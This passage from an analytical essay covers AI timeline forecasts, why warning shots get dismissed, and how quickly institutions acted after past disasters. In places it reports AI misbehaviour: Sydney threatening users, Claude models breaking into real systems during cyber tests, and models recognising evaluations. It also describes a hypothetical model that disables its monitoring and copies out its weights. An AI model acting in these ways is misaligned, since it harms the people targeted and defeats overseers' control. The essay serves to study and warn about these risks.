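Forecasts differ widely, but most recent changes have moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when a company would rather do its research with AIs alone than with the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

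They calculate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had used their fastest model to estimate the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also underestimated progress. In January, she predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

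Christiano, who argued for gradual progress (see the second section), has also become more worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The economist Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo sees a chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

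### Telling the two curves apart

The level of capability is a poor early test of acceleration. In the earlier example, the next doubling takes 6 months. After a year, capability has grown 4-fold if the doubling time is constant and 4.9-fold if each doubling takes 80% as long as the last. That 22% difference is well within the measurement uncertainty, since the upper bound on Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times METR's estimate. After 18 months the difference is large, 17-fold growth compared with 8-fold, but if progress is accelerating, a danger three doublings away would have arrived more than three months before then.

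The pace of progress changes sooner. In the same example, it rises by two-thirds in the first year if progress accelerates and stays the same if it doesn't. A rise of that size would take METR's estimate for Anthropic from 1.9 times the old rate to about 3.2, outside the current interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To detect such a rise, METR would have to repeat its assessment every few months, using the same index and including unreleased models, because each estimate needs months of data.

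*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

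Other measurements would test individual stages of the feedback loop. Repeating METR's randomised experiment with each new model, on several kinds of research, would show whether better AI keeps adding as much labour as before. If Anthropic's researchers spent a growing share of their time waiting for computing power, y would be falling. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, AI would be starting to do the part of research that has improved least.

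Most of these measurements require access to a company's internal data. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators and plans to have them monitor key metrics, such as the share of research that AI performs.

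## Would a warning sign be recognised?

Measuring AI progress more often helps only if people accept what the measurements mean. The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that they will. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation, because one person may call an event a near-disaster while another calls it a minor, already patched bug.

Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found it funny. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated the threats as a bug to patch. Similar personas later appeared in other companies' models, probably because those models had learned from articles and posts about Sydney, and by then hardly anyone was surprised.

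By definition, a warning shot does no serious harm, so anyone inclined to dismiss it can point to the lack of harm. Someone who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot has therefore not committed to being convinced by any particular event. Gwern adds that early attempts at deception will look clumsy and even endearing, like a small child's threat to kill someone. Adults laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems.

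Surviving a danger is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. Yet some people cite the near misses of the Cold War to show that nuclear war was never likely.

A weakness in Gwern's argument is that investigators find many ignored warnings after an accident partly because they look for them. Some people are right to dismiss a warning sign, but investigators seldom look at factories that had the same faults and never blew up, so nobody knows how often such faults come before a disaster.

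Two reasonable people can also disagree about a warning sign simply because they started from different beliefs. The table gives the probability each would assign to a danger after seeing some evidence.

| Evidence | Started at 2% | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One sign that is 3 times as likely if the danger is real | 6% | 75% |
| Three such signs, independent of one another | 36% | 96% |
| One sign that is 100 times as likely if the danger is real | 67% | 99% |

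After one weak warning sign, a skeptic can still think the danger is unlikely while someone already worried becomes more confident that it is real, without either making a mistake. They will come to agree only if the evidence is strong or if the skeptic keeps count of the weak signs.

Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. It later walked back this explanation, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic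 Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

Anthropic's first explanation would fit a model that believed it was in an exercise and attacked the targets it was given, but not one that noticed the systems were real and carried on. The same outside partner built all four tests, so the incidents are not independent signs, and their number is little help in deciding which of these happened.

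### Eight conditions for a warning shot

The essay on warning shots that the first section cited, published in mid-2026, is an attempt to predict which events would persuade people. Its authors think that building superintelligence with anything like today's knowledge would kill everyone, and they want policymakers to act without waiting for a disaster. They list eight conditions that an event must meet to bring about an effective response:

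- It is likely to happen, given what people know now.
- It is timely, meaning that it happens while prevention is still possible.
- It is visceral, so that it makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
- It is unexpected, far enough outside what its audience thought plausible that they reconsider their beliefs.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
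- It produces a backlash against AI development, instead of enthusiasm for more.
- A worked-out policy is available, with people in a position to argue for it.

The paper assesses three kinds of event against the first seven conditions. It leaves out the last because that condition depends on what advocates have prepared, not on the event.

A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would probably fail as a warning sign, mainly because it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and do not know where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they proved that someone had engineered a virus, they would still have to show that AI had made a difference. An AI company might find the attacker's conversations in its records, but it may not have kept them and would have a motive to conceal them. A careful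 attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a model that no company monitors. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because AI would probably help to develop the vaccine.

Military uses of AI mostly fail as warning signs because they arrive gradually and look useful. About 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to find targets. Language models have made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from earlier image-recognition models, but most of this work is secret. Armed robots are far more visible, but when Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, the public treated it as news about the defense industry. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, which makes people want more robots. If police used armed robots against a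 crowd in a rich democracy, the shock might be greater, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer instead of the companies that develop advanced AI.

Another example in the paper is software that lets one drone defeat ten others with the same hardware. This could alarm military planners, who would understand what it meant. They would probably respond by spending more on AI.

Cyberattacks on infrastructure are easier to attribute to AI. When attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly they changed their code showed that they were using AI agents. An attack can also be visceral if it disrupts daily life. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, caused shortages and panic buying, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's control systems. But a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours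 made little lasting impression outside the security community. Attacks have also been getting worse for years, and experts have long predicted them, so another may be neither sudden nor unexpected. The paper predicts that any backlash will turn into demand for AI that defends computers, at least until people stop believing that such defenses work.

There will be many events, so one may meet all seven conditions even if most do not. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would meet all seven only 21% of the time. Among ten such events, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one met them all. That figure may be too high, because the essay's cases tend to fail the same condition. A pandemic, a drone and a cyberattack each give people a reason to want more AI. If the next ten events share that weakness, the chance that at least one meets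 all seven conditions is not much higher than the chance for a single event.

Some of the conditions may be too strict. The paper accepts that society could wake up to the danger without a sudden event, though it considers this much harder. It also accepts that effective rules might come out of many small steps, but doubts that there is time for them. The conditions also measure how persuasive an event is, not how much it reveals. A disaster wrongly blamed on AI could meet all of them, while a laboratory result from which specialists learned a great deal would not meet the requirement to be visceral.

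### If better defenses count as success

The essay counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to restraint on AI development. This definition follows from the essay's premise that nothing else would prevent extinction, but it determines much of the result in advance. If a cyberattack led power companies to replace their old software, the essay would count that as diverted backlash, even though the next attack would do less harm.

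Better defenses are a large part of the response anyone would want to a warning about pandemics or cyberattacks, and they don't require agreement with rivals. But governments' record of responding to warnings may not look better even when defenses are counted. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths by the essay's figures, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or improve ventilation, none of which requires restraining an industry.

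Defenses can also raise the level of capability at which an AI that escapes its developers' control becomes dangerous. Under the formula in the first section, raising that level by a factor of m adds d × log₂(m) to the response window. If capability doubles every 4 months and defenses double the dangerous level, society gains 4 months.

However, the gain disappears if demand for defensive AI speeds up AI development enough. With three doublings left at 4 months each, the window is 12 months. Doubling the dangerous level adds a fourth doubling, which extends the window to 16 months. But if the extra investment also shortens the doubling time to 3 months, the four doublings take 12 months and society gains no time. A government program to build the most capable defensive AI might have that effect, though new software for a water utility is unlikely to.

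Such defenses do little against some other dangers. An AI that its developers trust with their own computers does not need to break into them, and secure power stations would not stop one that relied on persuasion. The essay is right that those cases call for restraint, but it goes too far if readers take it to mean that responses short of restraint are worthless.

### Misjudging exponential growth

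People may also recognise a sign correctly and still misjudge how long they have to respond. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to extend a short series of numbers by intuition. In one series, an index of pollution rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. At that rate, it would reach about 22,000 five years later. People's guesses were far too low. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one, and the error was larger when growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and people who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better.

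If capability doubles every 4 months, an estimate that is ten times too low is off by about 13 months of progress. The error is larger for someone who expects capability to keep rising by the same amount. Suppose capability has risen from 4 to 8 in the past 4 months and the dangerous level is 64. A person who expects another 4 units every 4 months will think 56 months remain, when only 12 do.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a related error outside the laboratory. They used US surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly installments, and then what interest rate this implied. Someone who answers $1,200 is likely to say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan each month and so doesn't have the full $1,000 for the whole year. Nearly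 everyone guessed too low. Households with a larger error borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them. This doesn't prove that the error caused the borrowing, and judging a loan is not the same as judging a trend, but it suggests that the mistake persists when people's own money is at stake.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading quickly. In the first, participants described the growth in cases as closer to a straight line than it was. In the other two, the researchers instructed some participants to avoid this mistake. Those participants gave higher estimates of growth and, as a result, supported social distancing more.

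This result is more hopeful than Wagenaar and Sagaria's, but the instructions in 2020 concerned a danger that people were already following in the news. The researchers also measured the effect immediately, so it may have faded. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found that people made smaller errors when they read about doubling times instead of percentage growth rates. The typical participant answered correctly when asked how much time a measure would gain instead of how many cases it would avoid. Officials who want the public to understand AI progress should therefore say how many months remain before AI reaches a given level, but nobody knows which level to name.

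### Getting used to each step

Sydney's later history illustrates what safety researchers call the normalization of deviance. When something goes wrong but causes no harm, people conclude that the danger was exaggerated and accept a little more risk the next time. Gwern thinks most complex accidents happen this way, since a plane crash or a factory explosion usually takes several overlapping faults that people had come to tolerate.

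Warning signs that worsen exponentially can go unrecognised if each is compared only with the last. If capability doubles every 4 months and the severity of signs grows in proportion, monthly signs are each about 19% worse than the one before, and weekly signs about 4% worse. An observer who notices only when a sign is twice as bad as the previous one will never notice, even though the signs become eight times worse in a year. The same observer would notice after 4 months by comparing each new sign with a fixed one, such as the worst case of the previous January.

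More reports can therefore make a trend harder to see if readers compare each report only with the one before. Official ratings can hide a trend in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low", from "very low" in February. Readers can't tell from these words how much the estimate rose. The change sounds small, but if "very low" meant one chance in a thousand and "low" meant one in a hundred, the estimated risk would have risen tenfold in six months.

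Attention is also limited. According to The Next Web, most news coverage led with the new rating rather than what the site considered the document's most serious disclosure. The disclosure was that the filters did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months after Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards against biological weapons described in the fourth section. Anthropic had acted on its warning but did not notice that part of the response was missing.

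Habituation isn't inevitable. Grace's account, in the third section, is that each sign makes it easier for the next person to speak up. Her account and Gwern's can both be true of the same society, because some people add each sign to the earlier ones while others forget it once a patch is out. The three weak signs in the table above moved the skeptic from 2% to 36%, but a skeptic who went back to 2% after each one would never get past 6%.

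### Tests that might miss the danger

Specialists face a different difficulty, because their methods may not detect a danger that exists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this problem in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

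The reviewers agreed with the low rating mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to training meant to give models good aims. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a fuller investigation might have found the monitoring better or worse.

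The low rating relied mainly on the models' limited capability. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but limited capability offers less protection with every doubling. Anthropic's report covered models up to 15 July, and the review appeared 14 weeks later. On a trend that doubles every 4 months, capability rises by about 70% in that time. By the time anyone could read the reviewers' judgment of July's models, its main basis had therefore become less true.

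Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations. The models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A model might also be misaligned only in circumstances that are hard to find. The report argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable evidence while each model resembles the last, but a sudden change with scale would make it useless, and the argument would look just as convincing right before that change.

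METR had raised such doubts before. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. METR (2026) questioned how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, because the model may notice when it is being tested. In May, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but thought Anthropic's February report didn't give adequate evidence for this. METR and Anthropic have repeatedly agreed about the level of risk but disagreed about whether the company had demonstrated it. Their agreement offers outsiders some reassurance, but it rests largely on expert judgment about what models cannot yet do, and that judgment becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

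Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for the break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR. That delay of about seven months is nearly two doublings at a doubling time of 4 months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The wider search makes it less likely that a similar break-in remains undiscovered, but it is weaker evidence against misconduct that Claude might fail to recognise or choose not to report.

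Full access to the evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity either. METR found that much of the confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. Staff at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence.

### Evidence that would be hard to dismiss

Agreeing on a threshold before the test (see the fourth section) answers part of Gwern's objection, because people then say what would convince them before they know the result. But thresholds need interpretation too. METR did not publish its view that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold until November, nearly four months later. By August, Anthropic had also updated its safety policy's threshold for automated research. There can be good reasons to correct a badly written threshold, but a company that does so while its models are close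 to it gives critics and defenders something new to argue about.

A strong warning sign would have no likely innocent explanation. One example is a model that, without being asked, switches off its monitoring, copies its weights to an outside computer and deletes the record. Skeptics could still object that the model was imitating science fiction or treating the situation as a game. Researchers can test those objections by running the same model many times with small changes. They can remove wording that suggests a story, make it plain that the computers are real, or tell the model directly to stop. If the behavior disappears after one of these changes, the skeptics have probably found the cause, but if it continues through all of them, few innocent explanations remain.

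The audits that produce reassuring results also need testing. Auditors could examine a set of models without knowing which ones other researchers had trained to have hidden aims. If they caught only half of these, a clean result on a new model would be weak evidence that it had no hidden aims. Even if they caught 20 out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Planted aims may also be easier to find than aims that arose by accident. Still, such a test would quantify the doubt that Jurkovic and colleagues could describe only in words.

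Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field is not ready for auditors who only verify companies' claims, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may also score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists, who gain less than company employees do from faster AI development, can form their own views. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose friendly ones.

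Companies sometimes have a reason to withhold evidence. For example, some of what Anthropic withheld about accelerating research probably could have helped its competitors. Records of a model's misconduct, such as a transcript in which it disables its monitoring, may embarrass a company or expose a weakness that it has to fix before publishing them, but competitors can learn little from them about how to train a more capable model.

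## How fast institutions acted on earlier warnings

People who accept a warning still need time to act on it. After the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two binding conventions within five months. They took 13 years from the first scientific warning to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

The political scientist John Kingdon's account of policy change helps explain the difference. In his view, major change becomes possible when, at the same time, people recognize a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and politics favors action, for instance because the public mood has shifted. A policy window is the short period when all three conditions hold. Change also depends on what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, people who push their solution while the window is open.

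The four stages of a response in the first section happen in sequence, so their lengths add up. Kingdon's conditions can develop at the same time, so the window opens when the last one is met. Suppose that after a warning sign, people need 2 months to recognise the problem, experts need 12 months to work out a solution, and politics takes 8 months to turn favorable. The window opens after 12 months. If experts prepare the solution beforehand, it opens after 8 months, when politics turns favorable. Advance planning may therefore save less than the 9 months estimated earlier. If political interest fades before a solution is ready, the window may not open at all.

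### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radioactive material had no detectable effect on anyone's health. But about 140,000 people left the area, and Americans were already nervous because a film about a similar accident had opened 12 days earlier.

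The nuclear industry moved quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Officials and power companies met on 17 August to discuss a new safety institute, according to papers from Mattson (1979), who led the regulator's task force on the lessons of the accident. In October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO inspects plants, sets standards and lets its members compare their results, so a company that runs a plant badly has to answer to the others.

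All of Kingdon's conditions held in the United States. The companies also had a selfish reason to act, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The regulator changed its rules on emergency planning, operator training and much else.

Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but no treaty followed. The harm had not crossed a border, and the accident had exposed faults that the United States could correct by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its safety standards but left them voluntary. In 1982 it began sending experts to inspect plants when governments invited them.

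### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant measured abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure and did not disclose its full extent until 25 August.

By then the treaties were nearly ready. According to the IAEA's bulletin, its board called a special session soon after the accident, and experts from 62 countries then drafted the two treaties within five weeks, by mid-August. Governments adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which came into force on 27 October, requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material into another country. The other treaty covers emergency assistance.

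Several things made this speed possible. Radioactive fallout had reached much of Europe and clearly came from one reactor, so few governments could treat the accident as another country's problem. The Soviet leadership had begun to favor more openness. The experts could also base their drafts on nonbinding guidelines that the IAEA had issued on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

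The agency's existence may have mattered most. The Soviet Union was already a member, and both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's specialists. Without it, governments would first have had to agree on who should call the meeting. Negotiations can take far longer even when a forum exists. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years, though it was a much more complicated treaty.

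However, neither convention made a reactor safer. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, found that serious safety problems remained at Soviet-designed plants five years after the accident. International safety standards were still voluntary. Some governments wanted to make them mandatory, but others, including the United States, thought this would infringe on national sovereignty. An earlier GAO report, also called *Nuclear Power Safety*, recorded another American objection, that negotiators would settle on standards weak enough for every country to accept. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994.

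Prevention also took longer because investigators had to find out what had gone wrong. The Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* reports that John Ahearne, a former head of the US nuclear regulator, said it took several years of analysis after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to reach conclusions about how to prevent such accidents. Governments could agree to warn one another without those conclusions. Likewise, a rule that only required AI developers to report escaped models could come much sooner than a rule about how to build models that don't escape.

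The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. The IAEA had more experience by then, but its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. An existing agency can therefore shorten negotiations when governments want a treaty, but it can't create that political will.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone.

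Governments therefore took 13 years to respond, or two if counted from the warning shot, but the shorter figure leaves out 11 years of preparation. By 1985 the UN Environment Programme had brought governments together to negotiate. The chemical company DuPont, which could expect to profit from substitutes for CFCs, went from opposing regulation to supporting it. Its change of position removed the most powerful opponent, and the substitutes gave politicians a practical alternative to offer.

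Political support was the hardest condition to meet because Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation. The scientific evidence convinced his secretary of state, George Shultz, who pushed for a strong treaty. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, brokered compromises between countries. Without people like them, countries might have argued about the ozone hole for another decade.

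The protocol also dealt well with uncertainty. Governments started with limited cuts and deepened them as evidence and substitutes improved. Trade sanctions discouraged countries from staying outside, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply. The world has since phased out about 98% of these chemicals compared with 1990 levels. Lawmakers could regulate AI the same way, starting with rules that are probably too weak, as long as they can strengthen those rules faster than the technology outgrows them.

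The 13-year delay did less damage than it might have because the ozone layer can recover. *Limits to Growth* describes this kind of overshoot, in which a late response still works.

### COVID-19

A virus can spread exponentially while governments decide what to do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, called the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". The governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus could infect up to 80% of the population, yet they did not speed up their preparations. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month".

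According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government advised people on 16 March to keep their distance and to isolate if they were ill, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The inquiry concluded that an order one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. Earlier advice, when there were fewer cases, might even have made the order unnecessary.

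*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reached a larger figure for England. The researchers modelled the growth of confirmed cases from 3 March to 1 June 2020, then calculated how cases would have grown if the same measures had started earlier. Starting a week earlier would have reduced cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000, and shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

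Epidemiologists ran a more detailed simulation for the United States, which covered the spread of the virus within and between 3,142 counties. They used reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how fast the virus spread in different places from 21 February to 3 May. Then they moved the changes that began on 15 March one or two weeks earlier and ran the model again:

| Measures start | Fewer reported cases by 3 May | Fewer reported deaths by 3 May |
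|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 56.5% (about 646,000) | 54.0% (about 35,000) |
| Two weeks earlier | 89.0% (about 1,018,000) | 89.3% (about 58,000) |

If infections double every d days until measures stop the growth, starting the measures a week earlier leaves 2^(−7/d) of the cases. The English estimate, in which 26% remain, corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 days, and the American one, in which 43.5% remain, to 5.8 days. A week's delay therefore allows between 1.2 and 1.9 more doublings. By the same arithmetic, if AI capability doubles every 4 months, a delay of five to eight months allows as many.

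Other models give similar results. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites a model for Germany in which shifting the start of social distancing by five days changed the number of cases at least threefold. In a model for China, the epidemic reached 40,991 cases if measures started five days earlier than they actually did, and 351,874 if they started five days later.

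Critics think such figures are far too high. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cited a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study, which found that excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. These comparisons are a reason to doubt the exact numbers, but they have limits too, because countries differ in many ways and people often stay at home before they are ordered to. The simulations may overstate the benefit of acting earlier, because they assume that people would have changed their behavior as much a week earlier, when fewer deaths had occurred to alarm them. They also count deaths only up to a date in mid-2020, so some of the people they count as saved might have died in a later wave. The epidemic's growth is much less doubtful than how well a given order would have stopped it.

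Delayed data made it harder to know when to act. The American simulation assumed an average of 9 days from a person becoming contagious to a confirmed test, and 16 days to a death. When simulated states relaxed their restrictions on 4 May and the virus began to spread again, reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks, which gave a false impression of safety. Each further week that governments waited to restore the restrictions added about 32,000 simulated deaths by 1 July.

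*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that a fast-growing epidemic forces governments to decide before they can learn much about the disease. AI leaves more time to learn. A two-week measurement takes an eighth of a doubling if AI capability doubles every 4 months, but about four doublings if infections double every 3.6 days. Passing laws is more likely to delay a response to AI than collecting data is.

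Once the British government had decided on a lockdown, existing public health law let it impose one quickly. The inquiry found that using these powers gave Parliament less chance to scrutinise the decisions and led to rules that the public found confusing. The lockdown came less than three months after the virus emerged in January. That was too slow for the virus, but it would be less than one doubling of AI capability if capability doubles every four months.

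Experience from the first wave did not make governments respond much faster to the second. Scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic, and by autumn 2020 governments had better data and many more tests. Yet most again acted late, which the inquiry called inexcusable. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Governments were by then better able to recognise the threat and had better ways to respond, so politics was probably the main obstacle outside Scotland. In December, all four governments continued with plans to relax the rules for Christmas while cases rose rapidly.

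### After the pandemic

Governments had already received several warnings about pandemics. Within two years of the 2003 SARS outbreak, they revised the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks. The 2014 Ebola outbreak led to many calls for better preparation but no new binding agreement.

Formal commitments went further after COVID-19. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They revised the International Health Regulations again in 2024 and in May 2025 adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, the first global treaty devoted to pandemic preparedness. The agreement calls for faster sharing of information about new pathogens and fairer sharing of medical supplies. But the WHO has no power to enforce it, the United States stayed out, and negotiators left the details of pathogen sharing unresolved.

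The medical response to COVID-19 went better than the diplomatic one. Researchers shared genetic data as the virus spread, and in December 2020 the United Kingdom became the first country to start a vaccination program. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, considers the world better prepared in some critical ways. But wealthy countries bought a disproportionate share of the first vaccines, despite an international program meant to distribute them fairly.

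The largest gap is in preventing laboratory accidents. Governments did not ban the risky virus research that Soares mentioned (see the third section). According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as of August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work, but countries were coordinating little or not at all. Kingdon's conditions help explain why no ban followed. A solution existed, but nobody could show where the virus had come from, and the dispute over its origin made the subject more political. The pandemic may even have made a ban less likely.

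This is evidence that even a large disaster may not bring about an obvious reform. It is weaker evidence that people learn nothing from disasters, since vaccine research and disease reporting did improve. Those improvements did more to help people respond to the next outbreak than to prevent one.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major AI law can take when no single disaster has forced lawmakers to act quickly. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, Parliament and the member governments agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The process took a little over 39 months, and most of the law's duties applied only later.

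OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway through the EU's work on its AI Act, and 100 million people used it within two months. The final law contains a chapter on general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. This chapter has applied since August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, although regulators could not fine developers of such models for another year. ChatGPT also helped create a political opportunity to act outside the EU. Several countries set up institutes to study AI safety, but the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England produced only a non-binding declaration.

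The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps employers choose staff, took even longer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, which companies needed to show that they complied. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished.

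The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties under the AI Act, also lists delays in setting up national authorities as a reason. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* traces the amendment to a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Even the postponement took eight months. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

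According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which create realistic naked images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. This narrow ban could apply within about four months partly because lawmakers already had a bill open and nobody had to write technical standards first.

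Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic. Someone who wants stricter rules could make the same complaint about the delay, since more time helps only if lawmakers use it to write better rules or officials use it to prepare for enforcement. The postponement is also little evidence of how Europe would handle a dangerous general-purpose model, because the rules for those models kept their original dates.

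### The delays in doublings

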